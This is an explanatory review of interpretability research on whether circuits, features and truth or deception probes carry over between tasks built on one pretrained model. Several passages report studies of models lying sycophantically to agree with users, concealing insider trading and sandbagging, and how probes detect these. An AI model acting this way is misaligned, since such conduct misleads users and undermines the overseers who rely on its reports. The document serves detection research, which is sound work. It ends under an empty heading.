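# Do explanations and robustness carry over between applications of one pretrained model?

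## Whether different tasks use the same internal parts

Developers build many AI applications on the same large pretrained model, also called a foundation model. One developer trains it on broad data, and others adapt it to their own tasks, often by fine-tuning, which is further training on data for a particular task or behaviour. An explanation of how the model works in one application may not hold in another. Similarly, an application may or may not inherit the model's robustness, its ability to stay accurate when inputs change.

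Even without fine-tuning, a language model can add two numbers, name a capital city and finish a story. An explanation of how it does one of these tasks helps explain the others only if the same parts of the network do similar work in each. The parts that matter most here are attention heads, which move information from earlier positions in a text to later ones, and MLP blocks, which contain thousands of neurons each and transform the information at a single position. Both add their output to the residual stream, the running vector that later layers read. A circuit is the subset of these parts that produces a particular behaviour, and most research on sharing between tasks compares circuits.

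### Finding a circuit by activation patching

Activation patching needs two inputs that differ in a small detail and have different correct answers. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) uses a story about Matthew and Robert that ends either "Robert gave a ring to", where the answer is Matthew, or "Matthew gave a ring to", where the answer is Robert.

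1. Run the model on the first text and store the output of every head and MLP block.
2. Run it on the second text, but overwrite the output of one head with the value stored from the first. The rest of the network computes onwards from there.
3. Compare the model's scores for "Matthew" and "Robert" with those from an unaltered run on the second text. A shift towards "Matthew" means that this head carries information that decides the name.
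4. Repeat for every other head.

A patched head may change the answer directly or through a later head. Path patching separates these routes by holding later components, except those under study, at their values from the unaltered run, so that only the chosen path carries the change. Researchers start with the heads that act directly on the answer, then work backwards to find the heads that act on those. This takes a separate run for each component, so researchers studying larger models usually estimate the effect instead, by multiplying the difference in activation by a gradient. They then keep the highest-scoring few per cent of components, and their choice of cut-off affects the measured overlap between tasks.

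### The indirect-object and coloured-objects tasks

The story about the ring is an example of indirect object identification. Wang and colleagues traced a circuit for this task in GPT-2 Small, and Merullo and colleagues later found the same circuit in GPT-2 Medium. Some heads detect the repeated name, inhibition heads pass on a signal to avoid it, and mover heads copy the remaining name into the answer. In the second task, the prompt lists three objects with their colours and asks for the colour of one. Some heads again detect the repetition, this time of the object, but "content gatherer" heads then direct where the mover heads attend.

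Of the 32 heads that appeared in either circuit, 25 (78%) appeared in both. Four appeared only in the indirect-object circuit: three inhibition heads and one "negative mover" head, which lowers the score of whatever it attends to. The remaining three, all content gatherers, appeared only in the other circuit.

GPT-2 Medium has 384 attention heads, 16 in each of its 24 layers. The two circuits here have 29 and 28 heads and share 25, far more than expected by chance. If both circuits were drawn at random, each of the 28 heads would have a 29/384 chance of being in the other circuit, so the expected overlap would be 28 × 29 / 384, or about two heads.

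Comparing the overlap with random draws is a weak test, however, because some heads are useful for almost any text. Merullo and colleagues therefore traced two further tasks. The circuit for choosing a year later than a given one had 18 components, and it shared four (22%) with the coloured-objects circuit and three (17%) with the indirect-object circuit. The circuit for naming capital cities shared four of its 16 components (25%). They had picked the coloured-objects task because its solution seemed to resemble the known indirect-object circuit. The 78% therefore describes two tasks chosen for their similarity, and a typical pair probably shares much less.

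Their repair experiment is better evidence of a common mechanism. GPT-2 Medium answered only 49.6% of the colour questions correctly, and its wrong answers were always one of the other two listed colours. The inhibition heads were active, but spread their signal over all the colours. When the researchers forced these heads and the negative mover to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7% with no new errors. The mover heads, which the researchers had not altered, then attended less to the wrong colours, as the indirect-object circuit predicts. This result is more informative than the gain in accuracy, which is unsurprising because the intervention showed the model which colours were wrong.

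In larger models, the two tasks shared fewer of their ten most important heads, with five in common in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL, although several of the XL heads acted as movers in both tasks. The same mechanism can therefore recur within a model in different heads.

### Overlap between unrelated tasks

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested whether a task's circuit is specific to that task. They traced circuits for six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and school science questions, in five models. They switched off each circuit and measured how much this hurt performance on every task.

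When circuits were made up of attention heads and whole MLP blocks, removing a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit (5.4 points with a second tracing method). The circuits of two different tasks had an average Jaccard index (the number of shared components divided by the number that appear in either circuit) of 0.56. Two random sets that each hold a tenth of a model's components would score about 0.05, so the overlap is well above chance even between tasks with nothing obvious in common. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were heads, one of which attended mostly to the marker at the start of the text. These 17 components seem to do general processing that any task needs.

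Unlike heads and blocks, individual neurons were specific to a task. Removing a task's own neurons lowered performance on that task by 27 to 29 points more than removing another task's neurons did. Neuron circuits for different tasks hardly overlapped, except those for two sets of science questions from the same benchmark. But the neurons varied much more from one example to the next than heads and blocks did. Those that recurred in at least half of a task's examples typically made up about 4% of the neurons that mattered for any single example, compared with 89% for heads and blocks.

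Measured overlap depends on the tracing method as much as on the size of the parts. When Li and Subramani applied their two methods to the same task, the circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.23, lower than the figure for two different tasks under one method. This may explain why other recent results disagree. *Weight Patching* (2026) reports that six instruction-following tasks share a general organisation in Llama models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, but very few of the same heads or neurons. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that tasks in which Gemma-3-12B grades text share about half or more of their components. Its researchers also traced the same task twice, on separate halves of the data, and found an overlap at least as high as that between tasks. An overlap figure is easier to interpret when compared with this ceiling and with the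 overlap for an unrelated task, which gives a lower reference point.

Circuits that share few parts may still be able to perform each other's tasks. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) describes a test for this. The model runs on task A, but only the connections in task B's circuit keep their normal values, and all the others take values from a corrupted input. The resulting score, F(A,B), is divided by the score with A's own circuit, F(A,A), to measure how well B's circuit can replace A's.

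### The same task in different words

Models share more internal parts between different wordings of one task than between different tasks. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compared prompts that describe a task with prompts that only give examples of it. Of the heads that carry a word-like representation of the task, 73% were common to both styles, and they produced the same output in both. However, *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found average Jaccard indices of only 0.30 to 0.66 between the circuits for variants of one task, and for some pairs of variants, each variant's circuit failed on the other. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a separate circuit for each indirect-object prompt in two small models and found that the circuits clustered by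 prompt format.

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, showed that a circuit can carry over completely even when the explanation of it does not. The accepted explanation of the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Small is that it discards any name that appears twice. They added a sentence so that both names appeared twice, which by that explanation should leave no answer. The full model still scored the right name higher about 89% of the time. The isolated circuit did better, with an average margin for the right name of 2.72, against 2.12 for the full model. When the right name appeared three times, the margins were 3.17 for the circuit and 1.23 for the full model.

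The way the circuit was tested caused this result. To isolate a circuit, researchers replace the signals on every path outside it with averages. In this case, the replacement removed the paths that would have carried information about the other repeated name, so the circuit could only suppress the wrong one. In the full model, one of the relevant attention heads divided its attention between the two names. Nainani and colleagues then traced new circuits for the altered prompts. The new circuits contained every component of the original and 92% and 85% of its connections. This is nearly perfect reuse by the usual measures, yet the original description of the algorithm does not cover the new prompts.

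In arithmetic, circuit overlap predicts whether a model generalizes across formats. de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, gave 13 models the same sums in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. They defined each circuit as the top 1% of MLP neurons. Two random sets of that size would have a Jaccard index of about 0.005.

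| Format | Median accuracy | Overlap with the digit circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 |

Models with more overlap were also more accurate in English (correlation 0.75) and Spanish (0.58), while the correlation for Italian was not significant. With 13 models, these correlations could partly arise because some models are better at everything. But in 12 of the 13 models, the English problems that engaged the digit circuit more strongly were also solved correctly more often, which differences in ability between models cannot explain.

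Low overlap predicts failure more reliably than high overlap predicts success. When a problem in words did not engage the digit circuit, the answer was almost always wrong. When it did, a right answer was more likely but not guaranteed. In one Llama model, the uncertainty in the model's own output predicted accuracy about as well as circuit use did in English, and considerably better in Spanish and Italian. De Varda and colleagues say they have no theory of when the relationship between circuit use and accuracy should hold.

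### Shared heads and shared answers

In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (October 2026), Li, Khargonekar and Shen used artificial prompts to identify a set of attention heads, then tested the same heads on ordinary language. The artificial prompts contained long runs of the letters B and C in different proportions, and the researchers looked for the heads through which the proportion affected the model's preference between "yes" and "no". The language task gave 16 short reports, for instance on whether an item was open or closed, and asked whether one state had more support than the other. The researchers balanced the wording so that counting the words "open" and "closed" would not give the answer.

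The model, Pythia-410M, answered 77.2% of these questions correctly. Removing eight heads chosen only on the artificial prompts lowered accuracy by 8.2 points. Removing eight random heads from the same layers lowered it by 0.8 points, and removing eight heads chosen on the language task itself lowered it by 15.2 points. The heads chosen on the artificial prompts therefore had about half the effect of those chosen on the language task. An expanded version gave drops of 4.9 to 8.6 points in three models.

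Both tasks, however, end in "yes" or "no". Heads that help to write those words would produce the same result as heads that weigh evidence, and Li and colleagues state that their experiment cannot distinguish the two. Their other tests give some reason to think that the heads' role depends on the answer words. Heads chosen with the answer pair "various"/"successful" accounted for 77% of the effect of letter counts when the answers were "yes" and "no", but only 38% when they were "cat" and "dog". Heads chosen specifically for "cat" and "dog" accounted for 64%. Across 1,024 combinations of letter order and answer pair, a fixed set of heads met the study's standard for strong reuse in 6%. A fairer test of shared reasoning would change the form of the answer as well as the question.

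Even a head that matters in both tasks may do something different in each. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) gave models three facts about which points in a small graph are connected, and varied only the instruction. The models had to determine either whether a path led from A through B to C or whether A connected directly to C. They slightly changed the output of one head and measured the response in later ones. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, the first head's influence on the third more than doubled when the instruction changed.

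They then intervened inside Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B. The written instruction told the model to read the first fact, but they added to an early layer a vector representing the difference between "read fact 1" and "read fact 2". The model switched to the second fact, and the same later heads began to respond to that fact instead. A list of important heads would be the same before and after this change, but the description "this head reads fact 1" would hold only before it. This dependence on the task was stronger in Gemma, where knowing which task was active reduced the error in predicting a later head's response by 53.6%, compared with only 5.0% in Qwen.

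### Features shared across languages and tasks

Because a single head or neuron can take part in many computations, some researchers compare features instead. Here, a feature is an item in a large learned dictionary used to describe a network's activations, ideally with one meaning per item. The clearest evidence of shared features comes from comparisons across languages.

In a March 2025 study in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of 27 features in the multilingual part of the circuit, 20 were active for all three prompts. When the researchers replaced the "antonym" features with "synonym" features from an English prompt, the model produced a suitable synonym in each language. Replacing "small" with "hot" worked in the same way. These swaps are stronger evidence than a count of common features,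 because they show that the shared features have the same effect in each language.

The result has limits. Only ten of the 27 features had enough influence to appear in the simplified circuit for all three prompts, and the synonym swap required about four times the features' normal strength. English also acted as a default output language. Anthropic reports that the shared portion grows with model size.

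Other groups have found much the same in open models. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, studied grammatical properties such as number, gender and tense in two models of 8 billion parameters. When they removed only the multilingual features, classifiers for these properties fell close to chance in every language. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small models on different mixtures of five languages. They scored each feature by how evenly it was active across the languages, using the entropy H = −Σ pₗ log pₗ, where pₗ is the share of the feature's active sequences that are in language l. The score was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again towards the output. A four-layer model did not show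 this pattern, but a model trained without any English did, so the sharing in the middle layers does not depend on English.

Findings for the early layers are less settled. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) found that in Llama 3.2 1B, the most widely shared features were in the early to middle layers, and features specific to one or a few languages were in the middle to late layers. The two studies used different dictionaries and different definitions of a shared feature.

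There is less evidence that different tasks share internal parts, but the Transformer Circuits Thread gives one example. A feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was also active in astronomical tables, columns of costs and academic citations. In the citations, the volume number and the year before the journal was founded add up to the year of publication. Swapping the feature for one that handles 9 plus 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. *A Unified Framework for Decomposing Neural Representations* (Zhao, 2025) compared an instruction-trained model's representations of more than 60 tasks. The representations were largely common to all the tasks in the early layers, quickly became task-specific in the middle layers, and were refined in the later layers. The middle layers therefore appear to represent different languages similarly but different tasks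 differently, though these findings come from different models and measures.

### Benchmark signatures that did not hold up

If broad kinds of task used different internal parts of a model, its activations should show which kind it was doing. In *Do Knowledge- and Reasoning-Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* (October 2026), Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad tested this on five models with 7 to 31 billion parameters. They used 100 questions from each of 16 subjects in the exam collection MMLU, labelling eight subjects as knowledge (such as anatomy and prehistory) and eight as reasoning (such as formal logic and college mathematics).

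At the last word of each prompt they recorded three vectors per layer: the output of the part that mixes information between positions, usually attention, the output of the feed-forward part, and the residual stream. For each site they computed

R = ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖² / (tr Σ₁ + tr Σ₀),

the squared distance between the averages of the two groups, divided by the total spread within them. At the site with the highest R they trained a probe, a small classifier, and tested it on subjects that it had not seen. To judge significance they repeated the whole procedure, including the choice of site, for all 12,870 ways of dividing the 16 subjects into two groups of eight.

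On a meaningless alphabetical division of the subjects, a probe for OLMo 3 had a macro-F1 score of 0.802 when its training and test questions came from the same subjects, but only 0.574 when they came from different subjects. Guessing gives about 0.5.

On the real division, the probes scored 0.78 to 0.81 and were significant in all five models. But a classifier given only the text of the prompt scored 0.755. In a matched comparison, classifiers using activations scored 0.017 to 0.070 higher than those using text, a difference that was not significant in any model. The best site also changed when the researchers used other sets of tasks, one drawn from the harder MMLU-Pro and one mixed from several benchmarks.

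| Model | Advantage over prompt text (p-value) | Best site, MMLU-Pro | Best site, MMLU | Best site, mixed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.048 (0.29) | layer 3, feed-forward | layer 3, feed-forward | layer 5, mixing |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.070 (0.18) | layer 0, feed-forward | layer 0, feed-forward | layer 8, mixing |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.047 (0.29) | layer 1, mixing | layer 2, feed-forward | layer 11, mixing |
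| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.017 (0.44) | layer 11, feed-forward | layer 1, mixing | layer 5, feed-forward |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.051 (0.30) | layer 12, mixing | layer 23, feed-forward | layer 14, feed-forward |

No model had the same site in all three sets, and a variant of the formula for R gave a different site every time. When the researchers removed the variation that the prompt's wording could predict, the probes no longer reached the 1% level fixed in advance, though four of the five stayed below 5%. The adjusted activations still identified the individual subject with scores of 0.77 to 0.96, where guessing would give 0.06. The models therefore represent the subject of a question, but the study did not find a further signal common to knowledge subjects or to reasoning subjects. Checkpoints from training did not show one either. As accuracy improved, the average separation between the groups fell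 in OLMo and rose in Apertus.

The result does not rule out a moderate effect. Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad planted artificial differences of known size in OLMo's activations to test whether their method would detect them. When they fixed the site in advance and adjusted for wording, the method detected none of ten differences of up to two standard deviations and five of ten differences of four standard deviations. With only 16 subjects, chance often produced large gaps between activations and text, so an advantage below about 0.11 could not have reached significance even at the 5% level.

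## Probes trained on one task and used on another

A probe shows that a simple formula can read some property, such as whether a statement is true, from the activations at one layer, which is a more modest claim than a circuit supports. The model computes those activations anyway, so running a probe takes very little extra compute. Developers would therefore like to train a probe on whatever labelled data they have and use it in every application of the model. This works only if the activations represent the property in the same way when the task changes.

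### Fitting a probe and testing its transfer

To fit a truth probe, researchers give a model statements labelled true or false. They record the residual stream at one layer, either at the last token (a word or piece of a word) or averaged over the text. Each statement becomes a vector h of a few thousand numbers. A linear probe is a vector w of the same length, and its score for a statement is the dot product w · h. There are three common ways to choose w:

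- Difference of means sets w = μ₁ − μ₀, the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones.
- Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) sets w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), where Σ is the covariance of the activations within each class. This gives less weight to directions in which activations vary widely for reasons unrelated to truth.
- Logistic regression models the probability that a statement is true as 1 / (1 + e^(−w·h)). It adjusts w until the labels are as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights.

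To test transfer, researchers keep w fixed and use it to score a different labelled data set, using activations from the same layer of the same model. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. A value near 0 means the probe separates the classes well but in reverse order. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not test whether a cut-off chosen on the first task still works on the second.

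### One truth direction or several

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, argued that language models represent truth linearly once they are large enough. The truth directions they found carried over between topics and sentence structures. If this held generally, one direction could be a lie detector in every application.

Later results were less encouraging. Levinstein and Herrmann reported in 2024 that some truth classifiers failed on negated versions of their training statements. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, found that the directions separating right from wrong answers were nearly perpendicular across tasks. A probe trained on all tasks but one still performed much worse on the held-out task, and combining the other tasks' directions did not recover the held-out task's direction. *Do Hidden States Know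 More Than the Model Says?* (2026) reports similar geometry in five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Across two science benchmarks and a test of common misconceptions, no pair of directions had a cosine above 0.31, and most cosines were below 0.17 in absolute value.

Some of these studies probe whether a statement that the model reads is true, and others probe whether an answer that the model writes is correct. They also probe different layers, and the choice of layer matters a great deal.

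Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 on, probes trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect on new statements of this kind. On negated statements, however, their AUROC in layers 4 to 10 was about 0, because the main truth direction in these layers flips when a sentence contains "not". At layer 7 this direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance, against 10% for a direction that ignores negation. The two were about equal at layer 12, and the direction that ignores negation was dominant by the middle of the network. Bürger and colleagues had earlier concluded from layer 12 that truth occupies two dimensions, but Poulis and colleagues suggest that this layer is a transitional stage.

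A reversed score can also come from wording alone. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) measures how well a classifier does when it sees only the text of a statement. The negated city data repeat each pair of city and country with "not" inserted and the label flipped, so a classifier that has memorised the pairs is right only 35% of the time. The text-only classifier scored 0% when transferred between statements that one number is larger than another and statements that it is smaller. Published probes scored 7% for a model with 13 billion parameters and 55% for one with 70 billion. The 55% is far above what memorised wording would give, although it is close to what guessing would give.

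Probes transferred poorly to harder tasks even in the later layers. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on statements about how many of two listed cities are in a country, then tested it on statements about five. It scored 0.57, while a probe trained on the five-city statements scored 0.82, so the information was present but in a different direction. Probes trained on sums with one operation also got worse as the number of operations grew. Harder statements were also longer, so difficulty may not be the only cause. Difficulty could still explain why the probes in an earlier paper, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), transferred well to logical variations of simple statements but less well to question-answering benchmarks.

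The prompt changed the direction too. Adding "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement made the best direction nearly perpendicular to the one without it. Yet this instruction helped probes trained on arithmetic work on facts. A probe trained on two-operation sums transferred weakly without an instruction and reached an average of 0.96 with one.

### The truthfulness spectrum

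In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) proposed that both sides were partly right, and that a model has some directions that track truth in every domain, some that track it in only one, and many in between. They tested this mainly on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, using logistic regression on activations averaged over the model's response.

The collected statements were of five types: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. The ethical set had 4,000 examples and the others about 1,200 each. Two further sets contained lies of less ordinary kinds.

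For sycophantic lying, they asked the model science and mathematics questions, then repeated each question with a biography of an expert user who had already chosen an answer. If the model switched from its first answer to the user's, they counted the new answer as a lie. The model switched in 8.5% of cases. In the matching honest example, the biography and question were the same, but the user favoured the model's original answer.

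For expectation-inverted lying, the researchers told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. The user then expects false statements, so they labelled the true ones as lies.

Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own domain. Probes trained on one of the five truth types also worked on the other four. For example, a probe trained on definitional statements scored 0.99 on empirical ones. These probes did little better than guessing on the two lying sets, at about 0.55. The probe trained on expectation-inverted lying did worse than guessing on the five truth types, at about 0.28.

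The score of 0.28 is partly due to the labels. A probe that learned literal truth from the expectation-inverted set would learn it backwards and score near 0 on ordinary statements, while one that learned only something specific to the role-play would score about 0.5. The actual score falls between the two, so the probe seems to have learned a mixture of both.

A probe trained on all the domains together did about as well on each as the best single-domain probe. So one direction works across all the domains, but training on a single domain doesn't find it. This is weaker evidence about how a probe would do on a new kind of lie, because the joint probe was trained on examples of every kind in the test. When Azizian and colleagues left the target task out of their training mixture, transfer remained poor. Ying and colleagues themselves warn that new types of deception may escape even a broadly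 trained detector.

To separate general directions from narrower ones, one study trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the activations and trained another probe on what was left. Repeating this gave a series of perpendicular general directions. The first had an accuracy of 0.85 on logical statements and 1.00 on a benchmark in which a model conceals insider trading. The study then removed these directions, along with others that several domains shared. Probes trained on what remained were still accurate on their own domain but close to chance elsewhere. A separate test erased all the linear information about one truth type. Probes for the other types still worked on their own domains but transferred to only some of the others, as one would expect if different groups of domains share different directions.

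#### Effects of post-training

Post-training, which turns a text-continuing base model into a chat assistant, weakened the link between sycophancy and other kinds of falsehood. Probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 0.62 in the chat version. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the scores were 0.74 and 0.59. Ying and colleagues suggest that this separation may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, though they did not test whether one causes the other. In two Qwen models, the separation appeared only when the probes were fitted with a much stronger penalty on large weights.

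#### Reading a direction and steering with it

A direction can detect truth in many domains without the model using it. Ying and colleagues added directions to a middle layer of the 8-billion-parameter Llama as it processed 1,024 factual questions. They measured the change in log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer), where the wrong answer was of the same type, such as another person's name. Directions specific to one domain raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07.

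These effects were small and mostly changed how confident the model was in answers it already favoured. The questions were also factual, which suits directions learned from factual data. The general direction was trained partly on sycophancy, and the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm. The experiment is a reason to test a good detector further before using it for control, but it does not show that general directions can never steer a model.

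### Why perpendicular probes can agree

Ordinary cosine similarity compares two probes across all dimensions equally. But if activations hardly vary in some dimension, a probe's weight there has almost no effect on its scores. In the data of Ying and colleagues, most of the variation lay in fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions. They therefore used the Mahalanobis cosine, which weights the comparison by Σ, the covariance of the test data:

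cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / (√(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) · √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B))

The probes w_A = (1, 1) and w_B = (1, −1) have an ordinary cosine of 0, because 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0. If the two activation coordinates are uncorrelated and have variances 9 and 0.01, the Mahalanobis cosine has numerator 9 − 0.01 = 8.99 and denominator √9.01 × √9.01 = 9.01, so it is about 0.998. The probes differ only in the sign of their weight on the second coordinate, which barely changes, so they rank almost every example alike.

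For pairs of data sets, Ying and colleagues compared a probe trained on the first with a probe trained on the second. They used the Mahalanobis cosine, which is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. A linear fit on this cosine explained 98% of the variation in the transferred probe's AUROC (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, later explained why the relationship is so nearly straight. Let s be the gap between the average scores of the two classes, divided by the spread within them. If the classes are equally common and their scores follow a normal distribution, then

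AUROC = Φ(s/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When the best possible probe separates the classes very well, the cosine with that probe approaches

s / √(4 + s²).

For s = 1 these formulas give an AUROC of 0.76 and a cosine of 0.45, and for s = 2 they give 0.92 and 0.71. Both curves flatten as s grows, at similar enough rates that the AUROC is nearly linear in the cosine. The same researchers found an R² above 0.93 across three models and 24 data sets, including gender classification and general language benchmarks, whereas the ordinary cosine gave an R² as low as 0.06.

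The relationship is weaker for other kinds of probe, with R² falling to 0.79 for difference of means. Computing the cosine also requires labelled data from the new task, which could be used to test the probe directly. The measure is more useful for interpreting earlier work. Near-zero ordinary cosines, such as those in *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, are poor evidence that a model represents correctness separately for each task. The failed transfers that Azizian and colleagues observed are better evidence because they do not depend on any measure of angle.

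### Attempts to improve transfer

A probe may fail on a new task because it learned something that correlated with the label in the training data. For instance, correct answers might be shorter. Bhandari, M R and colleagues tried to remove such clues in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026). They placed the word "True" or "False" after each of the model's own answers and trained a probe to detect whether that word was right. A correct answer followed by "True" and a wrong answer followed by "False" were positive examples, and the other two combinations were negative. All four were equally common, so neither the answer's length nor the added word could reveal the label.

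The probes were small neural networks trained only on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA. The table gives the AUROC with ordinary correct/incorrect labels, then with the balanced labels.

| Model | TriviaQA | HaluEval (new) | PopQA (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.77 → 0.76 | 0.65 → 0.74 | 0.54 → 0.65 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.75 → 0.69 | 0.69 → 0.71 | 0.64 → 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.62 → 0.73 | 0.61 → 0.68 | 0.59 → 0.57 |

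Probes trained with balanced labels did better in five of the six transfers. In Gemma and Llama they did slightly worse on TriviaQA itself, which fits the idea that the ordinary probes had relied on clues specific to that benchmark. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the two kinds of probe use activations from different tokens.

In this study, difference of means was the weakest method on TriviaQA, yet for Qwen on PopQA it scored 0.67, well above the neural network's 0.57. PopQA asks about obscure people and things, and the models often requested clarification, which the automatic marking counted as a wrong answer. Some of the PopQA scores may therefore reflect how well the methods detect these requests.

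#### Choosing principal components

Another approach is to train the probe on only part of the activations. Principal component analysis finds perpendicular directions in order of how much the data vary along them, and a probe can use just some of these directions. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained deception probes for Llama-3.1-8B on role-playing scenarios, then tested the probes on a report about insider trading and on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms.

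For each of the top 100 components, a language model read the highest- and lowest-scoring examples, described the contrast between them, and rated how likely it was to apply elsewhere. Restricting the probe to the 19 best-rated components raised its score from 0.706 to 0.881 on the insider-trading report, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging. Searching for the best components with labels from the target data gave scores of 0.929 and 0.832. These scores are an upper bound and show that much better selections exist, but the search can't be done for a task without labels. The study covers one model and one source of training data.

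Keeping only the components with the most variance did far worse in both of these tests, and Bhandari and colleagues found that it could remove the information that transfer depends on. When they reduced Gemma's 2,304 dimensions to the top 32 components, AUROC fell only from 0.76 to 0.71 on TriviaQA, but from 0.65 to 0.54 on PopQA.

#### Persona coordinates

In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) derived the components from characters that the model plays. They had Llama-3.2-3B answer the same questions while playing eight deceptive characters (such as a spin doctor), seven honest ones (such as a fact checker) and a default assistant. They averaged the activations for each character and found the main directions in which these averages differed. Probes for other data sets then used only the first three directions.

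This improved transfer for most pairs of data sets, especially where ordinary probes had done badly, but it lowered some scores that were already high, including some from tests within a single data set. The five sycophancy data sets fell into two clusters, and ordinary probes worked well within each cluster but poorly between them. The persona directions narrowed this gap. The researchers repeated the work on only one larger model, with 8 billion parameters. Some test sets were tiny, and the smallest had 22 examples.

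#### A perfect score and a shared template

*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) reports an AUROC of 1.0 in all six transfers between lies about geography, science and history in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Each domain had only 12 facts. More importantly, every lie came from the same role-play instruction, while every honest answer came from a short direct question. A probe that detected the role-play instruction and ignored deception would also have scored 1.0.

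A later test in the same study trained a probe on role-played lies and tested it on lies from a bluffing game, then did the reverse. The average score within a model was 0.873. This suggests that the probe had learned more than one template, though this score is not strictly comparable with the earlier one because the later test encoded the activations differently to allow comparison between models. The direction again worked poorly for steering. Adding it to honest runs did not produce a plausible false answer for any of eight facts, and subtracting it from deceptive runs never restored the true answer.

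### Predicting whether code is correct

Moving probes between programming languages and benchmarks gives a more practical test, since automated tests can establish which programs work. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had two models write programs and then answer yes or no to whether each was correct. They trained some probes to predict whether the program passed its tests, and others to predict whether the model's yes-or-no verdict was right. The benchmarks were LiveCodeBench, which contains programming puzzles, and BigCodeBench, which contains practical tasks that use software libraries.

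| What the probe predicts | Model | LiveCodeBench | LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench | Same language | Different language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict is right | Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Verdict is right | gpt-oss-20b | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Program is correct | Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Program is correct | gpt-oss-20b | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.69 |

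The verdict probes did no better than guessing on the new benchmark, BigCodeBench. But BigCodeBench is hard even for probes trained on it, with verdict probes scoring only 0.64 and 0.51 and program probes 0.69 and 0.65. For program correctness, much of the apparent loss therefore comes from the new benchmark being harder.

Campos and colleagues also tried to improve transfer with an intervention similar to the activation patching used to trace circuits. They searched for a six-dimensional subspace of the activations that, when copied from one example into another, also carried over the model's yes or no answer. When the language changed, the score of a probe on this subspace in Qwen3-Coder fell only from 0.76 to 0.73, which was still about 0.04 above the best alternative. Random six-dimensional subspaces did much worse, so using fewer dimensions does not explain the gain. The method had no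 such advantage in gpt-oss, on a new benchmark, or when predicting program correctness.

Much of the successful transfer came from differences in difficulty between problems. When the language changed, methods for predicting program correctness scored 0.67 to 0.81 across all programs, but only 0.58 to 0.64 when ranking programs for the same problem. For Qwen3-Coder, a probe that used activations from before the model had written any code scored 0.89, as high as one with access to the finished program. Such a probe can help decide which problems need more checking, but is little use for choosing between attempts at the same problem.

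### Gemini probes on longer inputs

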